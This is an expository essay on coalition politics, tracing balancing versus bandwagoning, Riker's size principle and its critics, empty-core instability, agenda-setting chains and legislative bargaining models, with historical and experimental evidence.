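# Do Rivals Unite Against an Actor Who Keeps Winning? Counter-Coalitions, Balancing and Their Limits

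## What it means to keep winning, and why the losers might combine

Political actors rarely win alone. A party usually needs other parties' votes to govern, a state needs allies to win a large war, and a bill needs a majority of the chamber. Game theorists, historians of diplomacy and students of legislatures have all tried to explain who joins whom in such contests. They share an old puzzle about how anyone keeps winning for long when the losers, if they joined forces, would often be strong enough to stop the winner.

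One view is that no actor keeps winning. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) shaped much of the modern study of how states behave, wrote that in international politics "success leads to failure", because a state that gathers too much power makes the others oppose it. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, contrasts this with the belief that "nothing succeeds like success", which he says underlies every bid for world mastery. People who hold this belief expect each victory to bring in new followers and make the next one easier. Applied to politics in general, it suggests that a good enough coalition builder can always find another majority.

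Scholars have traditionally sided with Waltz, but practitioners mostly haven't. In 1947 the American statesman Dean Acheson warned the US cabinet that if Greece fell into the Russian orbit, the effects would reach Turkey, Italy, France and the whole of Western Europe. The disagreement affects whether outsiders need to intervene. If success provokes enough resistance by itself, rivals will largely contain a dominant politician or a conquering state without outside help. But if winners attract followers, early wins make later ones easier, and the winner becomes harder to stop the longer outsiders wait.

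### Resources, skill and record

A run of wins can have several causes, but most of the theory concerns only resources, such as votes, troops and money, which an observer can count before the contest starts. Waltz compares states by their capabilities. Stephen Walt, who revised Waltz's theory in the 1980s, argued that states respond to threat more than to power alone, but three of his four components of threat are still material or geographic: total power, nearness and the capacity to attack. The fourth is how aggressive a state's intentions look to others.

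An actor can be skilled at assembling support without having more votes than anyone else. In *Social Skill and the Theory of Fields*, the sociologist Fligstein defines social skill as the ability to induce cooperation in others. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) draw a more concrete description from the theoretical literature, in which a skilled negotiator keeps the coalition small, to make fewer concessions, and looks for weak partners, who will settle for less.

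Other actors also respond to a winner's record of visible wins, whether resources, skill or luck produced it, and they may read it as a warning or as an invitation. Napoleon said, "Conquest has made me what I am," and thought that his power would fail without new victories.

These distinctions blur. Waltz counts "political stability and competence" among a state's capabilities, so for him a very competent government is to some degree a strong one. But running a country well is a different talent from getting other people to vote with you, and when Waltz writes that success leads to failure, by success he means an excessive accumulation of power. A serial winner, as the term is used here, is an actor that wins political contests far more often than its visible resources would predict. That rivals unite against a serial winner as they might against a large army is an inference from the theory,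 and it has to be tested. There are reasons to doubt it in both directions. Rivals can't count skill the way they count troops, so they may become alarmed late or never. But an actor who wins by skill alone depends every time on partners who can leave.

### Three players and 100 units

A simple game shows where the losers' opportunity comes from. Three players, A, B and C, divide 100 units by majority vote. Each has one vote, so any two can take everything and leave the third with nothing. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, uses this game as a textbook example, and Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, describe it as three people dividing a grant for road repairs.

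Suppose A and B agree to take 50 each. C gets nothing, so it has good reason to break up the deal. C offers B 60 and keeps 40, and B accepts. Now A has nothing and can offer C, who holds 40, an even split.

| Deal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C wins B over | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A wins C over | 50 | 0 | 50 |

B is now excluded, as C was at the start, and can make A an offer. The excluded player can always offer one of the winners a better deal. Two winners who share 100 units can't both have more than 50, so the outsider, who has nothing, can offer a little more to one who has 50 or less and keep the rest. A three-way split is unstable too, because any two players can exclude the third and divide that share between them. Game theorists say that the game has an empty core, meaning that for every possible division, some group could do better by overturning it.

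B gave up 50 to take C's offer of 60, and then ended up with zero. A more patient B might have turned C down and kept the partner who was content with 50, expecting the next offer to break up the richer deal. So players may not always take a better offer, even though one always exists.

This game can illustrate most of the vocabulary of coalition politics. A coalition is any group of players who act together, and the group of all three is the grand coalition. A winning coalition has enough votes or power to impose its decision on everyone else, which here means any pair or all three. A minimal winning coalition would stop winning if any member left. Each pair is minimal, but the grand coalition isn't, because it can lose a member and still have a majority. The political scientist William Riker claimed that under certain conditions only minimal winning coalitions form, and called this the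 size principle.

A side payment is a transfer of money, office or policy that someone makes to win or keep a partner. In the game above everything is money, so every offer works like one. Real majorities often vote on things that nobody can slice up so neatly, and then side payments change the result. Buchanan and Tullock imagine that the road money comes from the three players' own taxes, so that each starts with a third of the total, and that repairs return only five-sixths of what they cost. In units of 100, each player starts with about 33. If two of them vote to spend the lot on their own roads, they end up with about 42 each and the third gets nothing. The project wastes money and a majority still wants it. But the third player could offer the other two 10 units each to drop the plan. They would then have about 43 each, the third would keep about 13, and all three would be better off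 than with the repairs. (The two could of course hold out for more.)

In a zero-sum contest, one side's gains are exactly the other side's losses. The division of 100 units in this story is zero-sum if we measure each player's result from an equal third; the precise term is constant-sum, since the total never changes. In a positive-sum contest, the players can increase the total, so everyone could gain at once. They can still fight over who benefits. If each unit spent on repairs returns two, two players who spend all 100 units on their own roads finish with 100 each, and the third still has nothing. But growth changes how much there is to offer a loser, and perhaps how badly the loser wants revenge.

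Whether a deal lasts depends on what enforces it. *Stability and Allocation in a Three-player Game* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2012) defines a cooperative game as one in which players can write and enforce binding agreements. If A and B could sign such a contract at 50 each, a later offer of 60 from C could not undo it. The players would still compete over who signs with whom, but they would do their bidding before the signing. In non-cooperative game theory, Serrano explains, players can reach only self-enforcing agreements, which each player still wants to keep when the chance to break them comes. Treaties and pacts between political parties are mostly closer to this second case, because no court will make a coalition partner vote as agreed.

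### The same game, ten times over

Now suppose the three players divide 100 units repeatedly, and A is good at this. In odd rounds A offers B 55 units for its vote, and in even rounds A offers C the same. A is in every winning coalition and keeps 45 units each time. After ten rounds A has 450 units, while B and C have 275 each. A has one vote, like the others, so it is a serial winner by the definition above.

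If B and C had voted together every time and split the money evenly, each would have 500, nearly double what each of them earns, and A would have nothing. Such a pact would be a counter-coalition, an alliance whose main purpose is to stop or defeat one leading actor. But the gain comes over the whole series, and B and C have to keep to the pact one round at a time. In round one, A offers B 55 now, while C can offer 50 now and the promise of 50 later. C will face the same temptation from A in round two, and without binding agreements B has to trust that C will turn the money down.

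Both opening answers are plausible in this setup. Someone who expects success to limit itself will say that after a few rounds B and C will work out how much they are losing to A. Someone who backs the coalition builder will say that A needs only one of them in any given round and can always offer that one a little more. The arithmetic is consistent with both answers, so the outcome depends on what B and C notice, how far ahead they look and whether they trust each other.

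B and C cannot easily tell whether A wins through talent, because luck can also produce a winning record. If every pair were equally likely to form, A would be in two out of three winning coalitions on average without any talent. A would then be in all of the first five about 13 percent of the time, so five straight wins would not prove that A is talented. Luck alone would produce ten straight wins less than 2 percent of the time.

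The advantage of a player's place in the order of moves can also be mistaken for skill. Agranov and colleagues describe a three-member legislature in which Alice, Bob and Carol have up to three rounds to divide a dollar. Alice proposes first, then Bob, then Carol, and a proposal passes with two votes. If all three proposals fail, each player gets a fixed fallback payment. If those payments are 20 cents for Alice, 30 for Bob and 50 for Carol, Carol appears to be in the strongest position.

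To solve the game, start from the end. In round three Carol needs one more vote, and Alice's is the cheaper one to buy, so Carol would offer Alice 20 and keep 80. In round two Bob knows this. Carol would want at least 80 to vote with him, but Alice would settle for 20, so Bob would offer Alice 20, keep 80 and leave Carol out. In round one, then, Carol can expect nothing if she votes Alice down. Alice can propose to keep the whole dollar, and Carol has no reason to refuse. (She has no reason to accept either, but a single cent would give her one.)

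Carol has the largest fallback but the weakest bargaining position, because she would be so strong in the last round that Bob would shut her out in the round before. Alice takes everything. She has to work out that Carol is the person to approach, but the rest of her advantage comes from going first, and she might lose it if the order of proposers changed. An observer who saw only the result might credit her with a rare gift for persuasion. Anyone who wants to attribute a winning streak to skill has to rule out this kind of advantage as well as luck.

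### What the others can do about a leader

In international relations, balancing means joining others, or building up one's own strength, against the most powerful or threatening actor. Bandwagoning means siding with the leading actor, out of fear or for a share of the gains. In the repeated game, B balances by making a pact with C and bandwagons by taking A's 55. Buck-passing means leaving others to resist the leader. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, give two motives for it: a state may want to avoid the burden, or it may expect to be relatively stronger once the others have weakened each other.

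Nazi Germany met with buck-passing, balancing and bandwagoning within about four years. When Hitler's troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, France tried to pass the buck. Its foreign minister, Flandin, told the British prime minister, Baldwin, that this was the occasion for Britain to take the lead in opposing Germany. As the threat grew, some leaders in both countries could hope that Germany and Russia would hold each other in check or fight to the finish. Britain and France turned to balancing after German troops entered Prague in March 1939, when they promised to defend Poland. In June 1940, with France close to defeat, Mussolini declared war on France in the hope of gaining territory, which Schweller treats as a plain case of bandwagoning.

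Scholars disagree about what bandwagoning means, and this affects any attempt to count cases. Waltz used the word for joining the stronger coalition. Walt narrowed it to aligning with the source of danger, and concluded that it was much rarer than balancing. Schweller objects that Walt's definition describes surrender, and that Walt looked only at states facing a serious outside threat. Such a count leaves out unthreatened states that join the winner for a share of the spoils. The objection seems right, at least if the question is whether winners attract support in general, so the definition above includes both fear and profit.

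Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany. Schweller asks whether the Soviets were bandwagoning to divert an attack from themselves or passing the buck to Britain and France, and he suggests that the two aims were the same.

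## Why winning coalitions shrink: Riker's size principle

The number of rivals left to resist a winner depends partly on how many partners the winner takes in. William Riker gave the best-known account of how winners choose that number in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). A few years earlier, the economist Anthony Downs had assumed that parties try to get as many votes as they can. Riker thought that they want only enough votes to win, and that any supporters beyond that are a burden.

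Riker used game theory to derive the size principle, which says that only minimal winning coalitions form if four conditions hold. The contest must be zero-sum, and players must be able to make side payments. They must also be rational, which for Riker meant above all that they want to win, and have perfect information, so they know who has joined which side. Real politics meets these conditions only roughly, so he added a looser version that others could test against history, in which people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger".

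Riker had little mathematical training, which caused trouble from the start. Damiani (2026) recounts in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* that Princeton's press asked Oskar Morgenstern, one of the two founders of game theory, to judge the manuscript. Morgenstern advised against publishing it and found even its outline of the theory "full of misunderstandings and gaps". Yale published the book after a more favorable report from another game theorist, Martin Shubik. Riker's idea is simple, but no one found a sound proof for thirteen years, and that proof covered less than he had hoped.

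### What a spare member costs

Suppose five players compete and any three who join together can win. The political scientist Robert Butterworth invented the numbers below in 1971 to argue against Riker, but they also illustrate Riker's reasoning.

| Winners | Total gain | Gain per winner | Loss per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | no outsiders |

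In a coalition of four, each winner gets 5. Any three of them could expel the fourth and get 10 each, because they would have one more loser to take from and one fewer winner to share with. A coalition of all five gets nothing because there is no loser to take from.

Dropping a member leaves more for each of the others even when the total stays the same, since 30 units give three members 10 each but four members only 7.5. This doesn't apply to a member who adds to the total. Riker allowed for coalitions whose total gain rises up to a certain size, and for these he ruled out only larger sizes.

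Leaders who can't see who has joined them will want a reserve. Riker imagined a body of 101 members in which two loyal blocs have 48 members each and five members are uncommitted. Each bloc needs three of the five. If its leader doesn't know which of them have already accepted an offer from the other side, three offers may not be enough, so the leader makes four or five and may end up with more members than necessary. Riker concluded that coalitions get larger as information gets worse. (Damiani objects that the leader could instead make better offers to just three people, and that Riker never explains why this wouldn't work.)

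This amendment is sensible, but it makes the principle hard to refute, because a defender of Riker can explain any oversized coalition by saying that its leader had poor information.

### Majorities that were too large

Riker saw this problem, so he looked for leaders who must have known they had more support than they needed. If his principle was right, they would try hard to shed some of it.

In Riker's main example, from the United States, the Federalist party all but disappeared after the War of 1812, and for about a dozen years nearly every politician belonged to the Democratic-Republicans. When Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, Riker wrote, he commanded "a relatively valueless coalition to which nearly everybody claimed to belong". Jackson confronted his opponents and drove some members out. Riker argued that these quarrels, some of which historians had seen as trivial or embarrassing,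 were how Jackson made a smaller party that was worth belonging to. Riker gave similar accounts of the Democrats after the Whig party collapsed in the 1850s and of the Republicans at the end of Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War.

Riker didn't suppose that these politicians were thinking of a law about coalition size. In his account, a party that contains two opposed interests can't satisfy either, so its leaders eventually satisfy one and let the other leave. This is plausible, but it differs from the mechanism in the table because members leave over policy, and the leader may be sorry to lose them. Slavery would have divided the Democrats of the 1850s whatever the party's size. Riker also chose the cases himself, and a fair test would have to include large majorities that lasted.

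In the presidential election of 1824, no candidate won a majority of the electors, so the House of Representatives had to choose in 1825, with one vote for each of the 24 states. By Riker's count, Jackson began with 11 states, John Quincy Adams with 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay with 3 each. The House could consider only the top three candidates, which excluded Clay, so he had to support someone else. After some states changed camps, Adams had 9, Jackson 7, and Crawford and Clay 4 each. Adams needed only one of the two small groups to reach the required 13. Clay could not make Jackson president without Crawford's help, and three camps would then have had to share the victory. Clay joined Adams, who became president and made him secretary of state.

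The result fits the size principle exactly. But Clay was also hostile to Jackson, and Riker admitted that one could find personal or local reasons for each decisive move. We can't tell from this case whether coalition size or those other reasons mattered more.

Riker also thought that winners tend to give their allies too much. As *Riker in the Tropics* (Leftwich and Laws 2012) summarizes this part of his book, leaders in the middle of a contest play it safe and give too much to followers they don't strictly need. Once they feel secure, they may drop the minor ones or keep giving until they run out of resources. Riker expected this of both the United States and the Soviet Union. Neutral countries and existing allies would demand more for their support, the arms race would get more expensive, and eventually both blocs would break up and other nations would take the lead. His prediction was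 at best half right, since the Soviet bloc broke up about three decades later but the American bloc outlived it.

### The member who pays to stay

Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory* follows the dispute that Butterworth started with a five-player example. Butterworth asked what the fourth member of a winning coalition would do if the other three threatened expulsion. Each of the four gets 5 in the coalition. Expulsion would raise the other three to 10 each and leave the fourth with −15. The fourth can therefore offer each of them 6 for permission to stay, which gives them 11 each and leaves the fourth with −13. All four prefer this to the expulsion, so the coalition keeps its surplus member.

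Butterworth proposed a different rule, the "maximum number of positive gainers" principle. It limits how many members can gain, but others may remain in the coalition at a loss.

Riker replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review* that this breaks the rules of the game. If three players get 11 each, they in effect form a coalition worth 33, but a three-player coalition is worth only 30 under the rules. This reply isn't quite enough as it stands, because 30 is what three players can secure against the other two, and they can get more if one of those two chooses to give it to them.

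But it is odd that the other two players would let this happen. Butterworth's list of payoffs leaves out the fifth player, who loses 20. The fourth loses 13, so together they lose 33, when they could have lost only 30 by staying together. If the fifth paid the fourth 2.5 units to stay out of the coalition, they would finish at −17.5 and −12.5, both better off than under Butterworth's deal. The three winners gain their extra 3 units only because the fourth player prefers paying to join them over staying with the fifth.

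Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in 1974 that neither man had tied his argument to a definition of a stable outcome. Riker had relied on von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition. In this game, that definition gives three players 10 each and lets the other two share a loss of 30 in any way that leaves each losing between 10 and 20. A coalition of three can produce such payoffs, but so can a coalition of four whose fourth member loses 10. The definition therefore doesn't determine how large the coalition will be.

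Shepsle's repair used objections and counter-objections. A member objects to a partner by proposing another coalition, without that partner, in which the objector would get more and the other members would get at least what they have now. The partner counters by proposing a coalition without the objector, in which members would get at least what they have now and anyone the objector approached would get at least what the objector offered. A deal holds if every objection has a counter.

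Suppose three winners split their 30 units into 12, 9 and 9. One of the players with 9 can object to the player with 12 by threatening to join the two losers and take 10 each. The player with 12 can't counter this and still keep 12. Matching the offer of 10 to both losers would take 32 units, and keeping the other current partner at 9 while recruiting one loser at 10 would take 31. So the uneven split fails. If the three winners have 10 each, an objector has to ask for more than 10, and the partner can always match what remains for the others. Shepsle found that only the even division, with three equal winners and two equal losers, met all his requirements. Even so, he thought that the forces that push coalitions down to minimal size don't necessarily keep them there.

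Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith found technical faults in Shepsle's argument and wrote a simpler proof in 1975, which they never published. They required what game theorists call coalitional rationality, meaning that every subgroup inside a coalition must receive at least as much as it could get by itself. A coalition of four has 20 units to divide, but each of the four possible trios within it could get 30 by leaving. Each member belongs to three of the trios, so the trios' payoffs add up to three times 20, or 60, but satisfying all four trios would take 120. No division can do this, with or without bribes. In Butterworth's deal, the three gainers have no reason to leave, but the fourth member and any two gainers receive only 9 units in total. These three could expel the remaining gainer and take 30.

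McKelvey and Smith extended the result to symmetric games, in which only a coalition's size matters, provided that a player who joins a minimal winning coalition adds less than the average share. For games in which a coalition simply wins or loses, they proved that every winning coalition either is minimal or contains members who could do just as well outside it. The proofs are sound, but much of the conclusion is built into the assumption that a subgroup will break away whenever it could gain by doing so, even if it would then fall apart itself. Theorists of self-enforcing coalitions take that possibility into account.

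Hardin (1976), in *Hollow Victory*, found that Riker's own argument covers very few games. In a symmetric game, it guarantees minimal coalitions only if players on the losing side do no better together than each would do alone. Butterworth's game doesn't meet this condition, because a single loser loses 20 and two losers lose only 15 each. Suppose instead that two losers lose 20 each. Three winners then share 40, while a coalition of four still has only 20. To give the other three more than 40, the fourth member would have to lose more than 20, which is worse than being expelled. The fourth member therefore can't bribe the others to keep it in, and the coalition shrinks to three.

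So Riker's argument, including its application to counter-coalitions, is safest where losers cannot help one another while they remain a minority.

### Roll calls and cabinets

Hardin also looked at votes in the US House of Representatives, which he thought "overwhelmingly" violate the principle. The winning side probably averaged around 74 percent, and more than a fifth of all votes were nearly unanimous. David Koehler, who collected the data, had read them as support for Riker. Hardin concluded that the House does not generally play the kind of game the principle applies to, and that neither Riker's rule nor Butterworth's seems to apply to large bodies.

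Lopsided votes don't prove that leaders gave away more than they needed to, though. Many bills offer little to fight over. A final vote also includes members who joined once the result was clear, and the leader may have given them nothing in return. A leader may also buy extra votes to make the majority harder to break, as Tim Groseclose and James Snyder later argued.

Five of the nine US Supreme Court justices can in principle write the majority opinion to suit themselves, so the size principle predicts five-member opinions. David Rohde's raw data on the Court do not support this prediction, as Hardin notes. Rohde separated out the cases he judged to threaten the Court. In the remaining cases, five-member opinions were more common than chance would produce, but so were opinions with eight or nine members. In the threatening cases, the justices joined in large or unanimous opinions unusually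 often. The sorting was subjective, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an outside threat can make a large coalition worth the compromises it requires.

Cabinets are closer to the situation Riker had in mind, because the number of ministries is limited and each party that joins takes some. Improta (2023), in *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe*, classified 698 cabinets in 20 countries from 1945 to 2021.

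| Type of cabinet | Share |
|---|---|
| Oversized coalition | 31% |
| Minimal winning coalition | 28.5% |
| Single-party majority | 16.5% |
| Single-party minority | 13.4% |
| Minority coalition | 10.5% |

Parties that formed a majority coalition took in more partners than they needed slightly more than half the time. In an earlier count covering 17 countries, Paul Mitchell and Benjamin Nyblade found that minimal winning coalitions made up 30.5 percent of all governments. These figures count against the strict claim that only minimal coalitions form, but they fit Riker's principle slightly better than they first appear to. A party that governs alone with a majority has no partner to drop, and adding these cabinets to the minimal ones raises the share to 45 percent. France, Finland and Italy account for 205 of the 698 cabinets, so countries where governments change often weigh heavily in the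 total.

Improta counts parties, which can also hide a surplus of seats. Two parties with 40 percent of the seats each would form a minimal winning coalition, even though together they would hold 80 percent.

Minority cabinets are a bigger problem for the theory because parties seem to give up offices they could have held. Thürk and Stecker (2023), in *Flexibel, stabil und effektiv?*, estimate that minority cabinets make up about a third of governments in established parliamentary democracies. In their data on 30 countries, the share rose from about 25 percent in the 1980s to more than 33 percent in the 2010s. Parties have electoral and policy reasons to stay out of government. Alfred Cuzán's analysis of 971 elections in 74 countries found that governing parties lose 4 percent of the vote on average at the next election, and other research has found an extra penalty for junior partners. A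 party that cares about policy can often get some of what it wants while in opposition. Between 1982 and 1988, a Danish minority government stayed in office despite losing more than 100 parliamentary votes, mostly on foreign policy, which it regarded as secondary.

Some minority cabinets are effectively majorities because another party has formally agreed to support them. The share of minority cabinets with such an agreement rose from 6 percent in the 1970s to 65 percent in the 2010s. Others survive because their opponents don't unite. A large party in the centre can seek votes from its left or its right, while the parties on either side, which together have enough votes to bring it down, can't or won't combine. Thürk and Stecker describe this as one of the conditions that favour minority government.

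### Allies after victory

Riker extended the argument to war. When one side wins a total war, it removes its opponents, and a coalition that was just large enough becomes a coalition of everyone who matters, which by his reasoning is worth nothing. The victors keep their zero-sum habits of thought for a while and start to quarrel. Riker concluded from the diplomacy after the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars that "the winning coalitions of total war do not long survive victory". He thought national independence movements fell apart after victory in the same way. Many scholars of international relations agree with him about alliances, but they usually add that allies also split because, once the common enemy has gone, they are the main remaining danger to one another.

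In *Victims of Success?*, Davis re-examined the cases these scholars cite and found that most don't fit the principle. The alliance against Napoleon, one of Riker's own examples, fits badly because Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain renewed it in November 1815, admitted France in 1818, and cooperated in some form until the Crimean War of the 1850s. After that war, Britain, France and Austria signed a treaty to guarantee the peace. Britain and France quarrelled over German reparations after 1918, but Britain did not intervene when French troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, and two years later both countries signed the Locarno agreements with Germany.

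Only the break between the Soviet Union and its western allies after 1945 looks like what the theory predicts. Even then, Britain sided with the United States, the strongest of the three, though under the theory it should have joined the weaker side. Davis thinks the allies fell out mainly because they disagreed about how to govern Eastern Europe, and doubts that the Cold War would have happened if the Soviet Union had been a liberal democracy.

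Davis sets a strict standard, however. Austria and Prussia defeated Denmark together in 1864, divided the conquered duchies in 1865 and fought each other in 1866. Davis doesn't accept this as an example, because the real dispute was over how to unify Germany. That is a good reply to the claim that allies fall out over the spoils, but a much weaker one to the simpler claim that victorious alliances don't last.

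A larger count suggests that former partners fight fairly often. According to *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, 26 coalitions have won wars since 1815, and in 12 of them at least two members later went to war with each other. This doesn't show that victory caused the later wars, since neighbours and great powers fight anyway. The paper's statistical results help explain why members fought each other in some coalitions and not in others. War between members becomes more likely when power shifts within the winning coalition, but only if the defeated side is not too powerful.

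By Davis's account, Tsar Alexander I opposed carving up France in 1815 partly because he thought a continuing French threat would stop Prussia and Austria from going their own way. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of Riker's claim, that allies risk falling out when they have nobody outside to fear.

### The people a winner leaves out

If the size principle holds, an actor who keeps winning makes many enemies. In a body of 101 members, a leader who wins with 51 leaves 50 outside, who need only one defector to reverse the result. If the leader keeps the same 51 members, nearly half the body becomes a permanent opposition. Changing partners spreads the losses more widely, but it gives even the current partners reason to expect that they will be excluded later.

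Riker's argument concerns how many people the winners keep. It implies nothing about what the other 50 do next, including whether they unite. Each of them can help the rest recruit a defector, or try to become the leader's next partner. Butterworth's fourth player tried to become the partner and accepted a loss of 13 to do it, although the two losers together could have done better.

A leader who fears those left out of the coalition can also bring more of them in, at greater expense. Leftwich and Laws cite Leonardo Arriola's research on African governments, whose leaders often respond to uncertainty by appointing more ministers. This makes the leaders less dependent on any one ally and makes it harder for potential rivals to coordinate.

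The pressure to exclude people weakens when the contest is positive-sum. Shubik told Yale's press that much of Riker's analysis would survive without the zero-sum condition, since people can have opposed interests in other games too. But the reason for expelling spare members depends on what they contribute. If three winners in Butterworth's game still shared 30 but each further member added 15, four members would have 45, or 11.25 each, and five would have 60, or 12 each. Nobody would gain by expelling anyone, and a leader who won this way would leave no losers. Campaigns for a popular cause often work like this, because every new supporter makes the others more persuasive.

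Growth in the total is not enough by itself to justify a larger coalition. In the earlier example, road repairs doubled the money, but a third partner would still have taken a share without adding to the total.

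## Why every majority can be outbid, and how an agenda-setter can use that

A bare majority can lose everything if one member defects. A division of the spoils is safe from this only if it is in the core, meaning that no group could do better by overturning it.

When three players, A, B and C, divide 100 units by majority vote, any pair can take all 100. A division is therefore safe from A and B only if they already have at least 100 between them, and the same goes for A and C and for B and C. Adding these three conditions counts each player's share twice, so twice the total must be at least 300, and the total must be at least 150. The players have only 100 units to divide, so no division is safe from every pair, and the core is empty.

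This proof holds however well A chooses partners and decides what to offer them. Some pair could always do better without the current deal, which is the formal case for thinking that no winner is safe.

This result depends on the rules. If A has a veto, B and C can't win without A, so the condition on B and C disappears. The other two conditions leave only one safe division, in which A takes everything. A core can also exist when voters disagree about only one thing. If three voters want tax rates of 20, 30 and 40 percent, no other rate beats 30, because two of them oppose any move up and two oppose any move down.

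But an empty core doesn't determine who can make the better offer. Suppose that only A may make proposals, and that B and C consider only the current vote. All three start with a third of 100 units. A proposes to split everything evenly with B, and the two of them vote for it. A then proposes 99 units for A, one for C and none for B. C has nothing, so it votes yes. After two majority votes, A has 99 units. B could now outbid A by offering C 50, but B isn't allowed to make proposals.

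### A chain of majorities

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that the same instability extends from dividing money to choosing policies. He treated a policy as a point on a map, with, say, school spending along one side and defence spending along the other. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. With two or more issues, unless the ideal points happen to be balanced in an unusual way, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. Someone who controls the order of voting can therefore reach any outcome they choose, including a policy far from what any voter wants.

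*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four policies, three voters, and an agenda-setter who makes all the proposals but has no vote.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The policy in force is z, which the setter likes least. The setter first proposes y, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to z. Next the setter proposes x, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to y. Finally the setter proposes w, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to x. After three majority votes, the group has adopted the setter's favourite policy, w, although all three voters would rather have kept z.

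McKelvey proved that such chains exist, but a setter still has to find one, which requires knowing the voters' preferences well. The strategy also works only if voters judge each proposal as though it were the last.

### Adding an issue

Riker later coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by changing which issues and alternatives are under consideration, rather than changing people's minds. Damiani notes that Riker often used the example of a 1956 bill for aid to build schools.

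According to Riker, a majority of the US House of Representatives, drawn from both parties, supported the school aid bill. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from Harlem, proposed an amendment to limit the aid to desegregated schools. The bill's opponents, most of them Republicans, voted for the amendment alongside northern members who wanted desegregation, and it passed. Southern Democrats had wanted the money but would not accept it on those terms, so they joined the opponents in the final vote, and the amended bill failed.

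The opponents were a minority on building schools. They won without changing anyone's mind about that, because a second question divided the majority. They didn't formally control the agenda either, since the amendment was Powell's.

Riker interpreted this as a cycle like the one in the table above. In a simplified House with three blocs of equal size, Northern Democrats like the amended bill best, then the plain bill, then no bill. Southern Democrats like the plain bill best, then no bill, then the amended bill. The opponents like no bill best, and whether there is a cycle depends on their second choice. If it is the amended bill, every option loses to some other option and the House had no stable majority. If it is the plain bill, that bill would have beaten each alternative in a straight vote, and the opponents defeated it by voting for an amendment they disliked. Riker also thought that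 they backed the amendment to split the other side, which fits the second case at least as well as the first.

In either version, the northern bloc could have saved the plain bill by voting against the amendment. But its members would have had to vote publicly against desegregating schools, so the manoeuvre could work even if they foresaw it. The weakest part of the account is the claim that a majority supported the plain bill. Once the amendment had passed, the final vote was on the amended bill, so Riker had to infer how the House would have voted on the plain one.

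### What the right to propose is worth

McKelvey's setter never loses control of the agenda, but in many real bodies several people can make proposals. David Baron and John Ferejohn published what became the standard model of this in 1989. In each round, one of the three players, chosen at random, proposes a division of 100 units. If at least two players vote for it, the game ends. Otherwise, a new round begins with another random draw.

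To find out how much the proposer can keep, consider what the others could expect after a rejection. Before each draw the three players are in identical positions, and they will eventually divide 100 units, so each can expect about 33. A player who is offered 33 has no reason to hold out. The proposer therefore offers 33 to one of the others, gives nothing to the third and keeps 67, or two-thirds. (The numbers are consistent with each other. A player has one chance in three of proposing and getting 67, and one chance in three of being the chosen partner and getting 33, which averages 33.)

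The excluded player would offer the partner more than 33, and the core is still empty. But the game ends when the vote passes, so the excluded player never gets to make that offer.

If delay reduces the money's value, the proposer keeps even more. When each rejection halves the money, a partner can expect only about 17 from waiting, so the proposer keeps 83. More generally, if a proposal needs q votes out of n and a fraction δ of the money's value remains after each delay, the proposer pays δ/n of the money to each of q − 1 partners and keeps 1 − (q − 1)δ/n. In a body of 101 members where delay doesn't reduce the money's value, the proposer keeps just over half, while each of the 50 partners gets slightly less than one percent.

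These results assume that players ignore the past, so they neither reward old partners nor punish anyone for leaving them out. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) explains that without this assumption, any division can be an equilibrium if the group is large enough and its members are patient enough.

In experiments, proposers get less than the model predicts. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, had groups of three people at Ohio State University divide 30 dollars under these rules, with no cost of delay. In the proposals that passed, proposers kept between 49 and 55 percent on average. Voters turned down nearly every offer below 10 dollars, as the model predicts, but they also turned down many offers of 10 dollars or slightly more, which it predicts they would accept. Among experienced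 players, only about a third of the proposals that matched the predicted division passed. Frechette and colleagues found that offers close to the ones people made had the highest expected return, so asking for more would have been a mistake.

The share of proposals that paid only a minimal winning coalition also rose with experience, from 69 to 85 percent, which is consistent with Riker's theory.

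Private communication can help the proposer, even though it also gives the other players a chance to organise against the proposer. Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman tested this with committees of five whose members could send each other private messages before the proposal. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, members competed for a place in the coalition by telling the proposer how little they would accept, and proposers took significantly more than in committees that couldn't communicate. Under a unanimity rule, where the proposer couldn't leave anyone out, members talked mostly in public and about fairness, and the results were more equal.

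### Voters who look ahead

Foresight protects voters from McKelvey's setter if the setter has to announce a complete list of proposals in advance. In the earlier example with four policies, suppose the list is y, then x, then w. Voters will accept y and then refuse to move, because they know that x would lead to w, and a majority prefers y to w.

The setter can do slightly better with a list of x followed by y. A majority prefers z to x. But if the voters reject x, the second vote will replace z with y, and a majority prefers x to y, so x passes. No fixed list of this type will produce w.

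Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that under such a list, the setter can obtain only policies that the starting point doesn't cover. One policy covers a second if a majority prefers the first to the second and every policy that beats the first also beats the second. Here z covers w, because all the voters prefer z to w and the only policy that beats z, which is y, also beats w. The set of uncovered policies can be small. McKelvey later showed that when voters' ideal points are close together, a setter with a fixed list can't move policy far from where it started.

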